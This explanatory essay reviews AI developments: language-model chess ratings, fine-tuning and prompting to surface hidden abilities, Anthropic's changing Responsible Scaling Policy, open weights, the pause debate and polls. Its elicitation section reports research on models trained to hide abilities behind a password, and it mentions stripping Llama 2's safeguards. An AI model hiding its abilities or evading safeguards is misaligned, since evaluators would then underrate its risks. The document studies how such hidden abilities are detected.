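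Prompts and reasoning settings probably account for most of the remaining gap. In ChessBench, listing the legal moves in the prompt raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. On the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro rates 623 with medium reasoning and 1963 with high reasoning. That difference is larger than the whole gap between ChessBench's results and those of Bhaskar and colleagues, who used high reasoning throughout.

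Their figures are also rough, because each model played only 32 games. A longer test would have been expensive, since some games with GPT-5.6-Sol cost more than $15. The leaderboard nearly matches their rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro but puts GPT-5.6-Sol, also with high reasoning, almost 500 points lower. It is reasonable to conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro plays at about 2000 to 2200 on the Lichess scale when it can think at length. A language model's rating means very little without the prompt, the setting and the rules.

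The best general models have overtaken gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but they reason before each move. Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranks first in Game Arena, uses an average of 16,255 tokens per move. Among models that answer without reasoning, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still led the leaderboard in November 2026, after OpenAI had shut it down. Its rating of 1643 is based on 118 games, which cost under four cents each. GPT-5.2 was rated 645 with its reasoning switched off.

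## Could safety tests find hidden abilities, and what rules were proposed that week?

GPT-4o played good chess only after someone found a prompt that made it write out the game first. A tester without that prompt would have underrated the model, and testers could underrate a dangerous ability in the same way. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, on the assumption that a little training on a task should bring out any ability the model has, even if the prompt is clumsy. In 2024 Theodore Chapman, a researcher in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars training programme, tested this assumption on chess with gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that could hardly finish a legal game.

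### Fine-tuning a chat model for chess

Chapman picked random positions from recorded games and asked the model for the next move. He counted the illegal moves, then used Stockfish to measure how much worse each legal move was than Stockfish's top move. He tried giving the model the whole game record in a single message, and also giving it the moves one by one, as alternating user and assistant messages.

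Small changes in wording had large effects. Repeating the instruction after the game record helped, but adding examples of correctly written moves made the model much worse. Among the prompts that nearly always produced something in the form of a move, the best led to illegal moves in about 5% of positions and the worst in slightly more than 25%. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made illegal moves in about 0.1% of positions as White and 0.25% as Black. If errors were independent, a model with a 5% error rate would get through 40 moves without an illegal one in about 13% of games, compared with 90% at an error rate of 0.25%.

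He then fine-tuned the chat model separately on each prompt, using the best of several moves it had proposed. This removed most of the differences among the prompts that gave the whole record at once, and the tuned models often chose the same moves. The models that received the moves as separate messages still did worse. None of the tuned models made legal moves as consistently as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

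With the best prompts, Chapman could not confidently say whether the chat model's legal moves were better or worse than the instruct model's moves. The chat model may therefore have judged moves about as well and mainly been worse at keeping track of the board. But the comparison is somewhat biased in the chat model's favor, because its average excluded positions where it made an illegal move.

Chapman concluded that testers can't treat a fine-tuned model's performance as an upper limit on its ability. Commenters on LessWrong thought this went too far. OpenAI let customers fine-tune the model only through its own service, which probably adjusted only a small number of added parameters. More examples or a more intensive method might have closed the gap. They also pointed out that GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge amount of chess in one notation, so the result might not carry over to other tasks.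 These are good objections, and Chapman could not settle them without access to the model's parameters.

Later work suggests that fine-tuning is still the best tool. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked against the best-hidden ability. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and a safety tester often doesn't. The two studies suggest that a careful tester should both fine-tune the model and try many prompts.

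### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic made this kind of testing part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, two days before the roundup. The policy dealt with catastrophes that a model would directly cause, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023).

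| Level | What places a model there |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | It obviously poses no risk of catastrophe. One example is a system trained only to play chess. |
| ASL-2 | It shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is too unreliable, or adds too little to what a search engine finds, to raise the risk much. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model, here. |
| ASL-3 | It substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. |
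| ASL-4 | Anthropic had not defined this level. Its guesses included models that could survive on their own in the real world or greatly speed up AI research. |

Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. For example, Anthropic would release an ASL-3 model only if experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject and failed to get seriously harmful help from it. Anthropic also promised to pause training if a model was approaching a level and the protection for storing it wasn't ready.

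Under Anthropic's policy, a model counted as ASL-3 if it could do the dangerous task either immediately or after extra work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. That work included fine-tuning, better prompts and giving the model tools. Anthropic warned its testers that a model trained to be harmless might refuse a dangerous task it was able to do, so a refusal was not evidence of safety. It expected that anyone with the model's parameters could undo the harmlessness training within the 1% limit.

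To avoid overshooting a dangerous level during training, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power. It would also test every three months, because prompts and tools improve even when the model doesn't. It designed the tests to give a warning when a model would still need about six times more effective compute to reach the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would just miss triggering the warning at one test and have four times the effective compute by the next, when it would still be a factor of about 1.5 below the dangerous level.

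This margin allows for growth in the model but not for better prompts, whose effect nobody knows how to express as a multiple of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could establish a true upper limit on a model's abilities. If it discovered a missed ability in a model already on sale, it would stop supplying the model to new customers and check for serious risks among existing ones. It did not expect to have to withdraw the model in most cases.

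The practice fell short within a year. In an October 2024 review, kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underrated its models. The tests in one area also had not been designed around the sixfold margin. Anthropic then dropped both the 1% rule and the sixfold margin from the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that specific methods go out of date and that the science was too immature to set a precise margin. Testers instead had to match the effort they expected from a real attacker. This standard is sensible but harder for outsiders to check.

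OpenAI also turned to outside testers that week, opening applications for a Red Teaming Network whose members would probe its models for dangerous behaviour.

### When ASL-3 arrived

Mowshowitz approved of the ASL-3 threshold but thought the policy "punts on quite a lot of the most important questions", especially on ASL-4. He guessed that a "4.5-level" model mostly wouldn't reach ASL-3 and that a "5-level" model mostly would. These levels were based on OpenAI's version numbers, though neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-5 existed yet.

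Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. This was between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4.5 in February and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) confirms that Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out in the same week as GPT-4.5, did not need these protections.

Mowshowitz was right about when companies would start to act as if their models were dangerous, but his guess about the abilities themselves is harder to score because the tests did not give a clear answer. Anthropic never found that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It used the protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out the need for them, and said it might remove them if further tests were reassuring. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its own safety policy, without definite evidence that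 the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic had also changed its rules shortly before the release. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, but it dropped the general form of that promise in March 2025. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by employees with sophisticated skills. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the company for changing its original commitments. One reader replied that Anthropic might not technically have broken them, since it had never declared Opus 4 an ASL-3 model. That defence is correct but narrow, and it shows how much depended on Anthropic's own judgement.

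### The policy in 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the promise to pause as the core of the 2023 policy. Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that promise in a complete rewrite, which it announced on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company argued that if it stopped while less careful competitors continued, they would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong protections.

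Anthropic now uses safety levels mainly as names for protections already in place. For future models, it prefers to argue case by case that the risk is acceptable. It publishes these arguments in regular risk reports, and outside reviewers examine some of them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but that admitting this openly was better than breaking them silently later.

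The question of missed abilities remains, in another form. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", but lists as a limitation of the argument that these may be stronger than it believes.

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to observe or expect progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible major cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain.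 Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

In 2023 Anthropic guessed that a model able to give AI research a massive boost would belong in ASL-4, and Anthropic would have had to stop training until the protections were ready. Under version 3.4 of the policy, a model that meets the research threshold leads to a list of planned measures, including ambitious security projects, close monitoring of the company's own AI development and outside review. Some of this work is finished. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, after comparing the system with the efforts of outside bounty hunters. The policy still produces useful safety work, but it no longer gives outsiders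 a clear point at which Anthropic must stop.

### Schumer's forum and open weights

A company can rewrite its own promises, which is one reason people wanted laws. On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a private forum with researchers, advocates and the heads of the largest AI companies. Everyone agreed that the government should do something, but not on what. Some senators complained that they couldn't question the guests. Mowshowitz thought the restriction at least let the guests talk to each other instead of listening to speeches. The better complaint was that the public couldn't hear what the companies were asking for. Mowshowitz himself was disappointed to see no sign of anyone discussing human extinction.

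One argument at the forum concerned Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. A critic reported that stripping its safeguards had taken $800 and a few hours of work, after which it gave dangerous biological information. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that people could already find such information online. Anthropic used a similar test for ASL-2, and thought the other leading models of the time probably belonged at that level too. So Zuckerberg's defence was reasonable for Llama 2, though not necessarily for its successors.

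Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, made the broader case for openness to the Senate Intelligence Committee the following week. He argued that open models would help America develop tools "faster than our adversary", but he accepted that companies should not release every model and supported common international safety standards. Mowshowitz replied that the adversary can also copy an open model. His main objection was that safeguards don't last once the weights are public. Under his "two-days-later principle", releasing a model also means releasing, two days later, a version that obeys any user, and the developer can't recall that version.

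Anthropic's policy supports parts of both positions. Anthropic did not consider merely possessing 2023's models a significant catastrophic risk, which favours LeCun. But it doubted that an ASL-3 model could ever pass its safety tests if the weights were released, because users could remove the safeguards. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how capable the model is. Mowshowitz joked that you can make an open model responsible "by having the model suck", which more or less concedes this point.

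### Whether to pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that a pause on AI development would probably do harm. She thought any realistic pause would be incomplete, and that developers would get around it or wait for it to end, while safety researchers would lose access to the improving models they needed to study. She was also optimistic about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because researchers can inspect and adjust every part of an AI system. She noted that we manage to teach people and animals without that access.

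The most popular reply came from the researcher David Manheim, who objected that she was attacking a weaker kind of pause than the one its supporters wanted. Mowshowitz focused on the claim that safety research needs the best available models. He argued that if today's best models are necessary, they are unlikely to be sufficient, because the models that matter will be much more capable. If they are sufficient, older ones would probably be enough too. This argument is clever but not decisive, because each generation of models might reveal problems that researchers have to solve before the next, in which case they would need a series of new models.

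Anthropic's reasoning in 2026 partly supports Belrose, because the company also feared that if careful developers paused, careless ones would take the lead. But it was writing about pausing alone, and it recommended that outside bodies govern all the leading developers, which is closer to Manheim's position. The case against a pause is much stronger when it is unilateral than when every leading developer has to observe it.

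### What the polls found

Mowshowitz thought politicians could support strict rules without losing votes. He cited polls by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, that found large majorities for its positions, including 67% to 14% on one question and 73% to 11% on legal liability. He warned that the questions were probably not neutral. People often agree with reasonable-sounding statements about subjects they have barely considered, and wording can easily move a result by several points, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 50. The 46% to 22% result on how to weigh unknown dangers against weaker known ones is less reliable, because almost a third of people chose neither side. Even the larger majorities don't show that voters care enough about AI to choose a candidate because of it.

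GovAI reports that companies' voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's, later served as a foundation for binding laws, including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.
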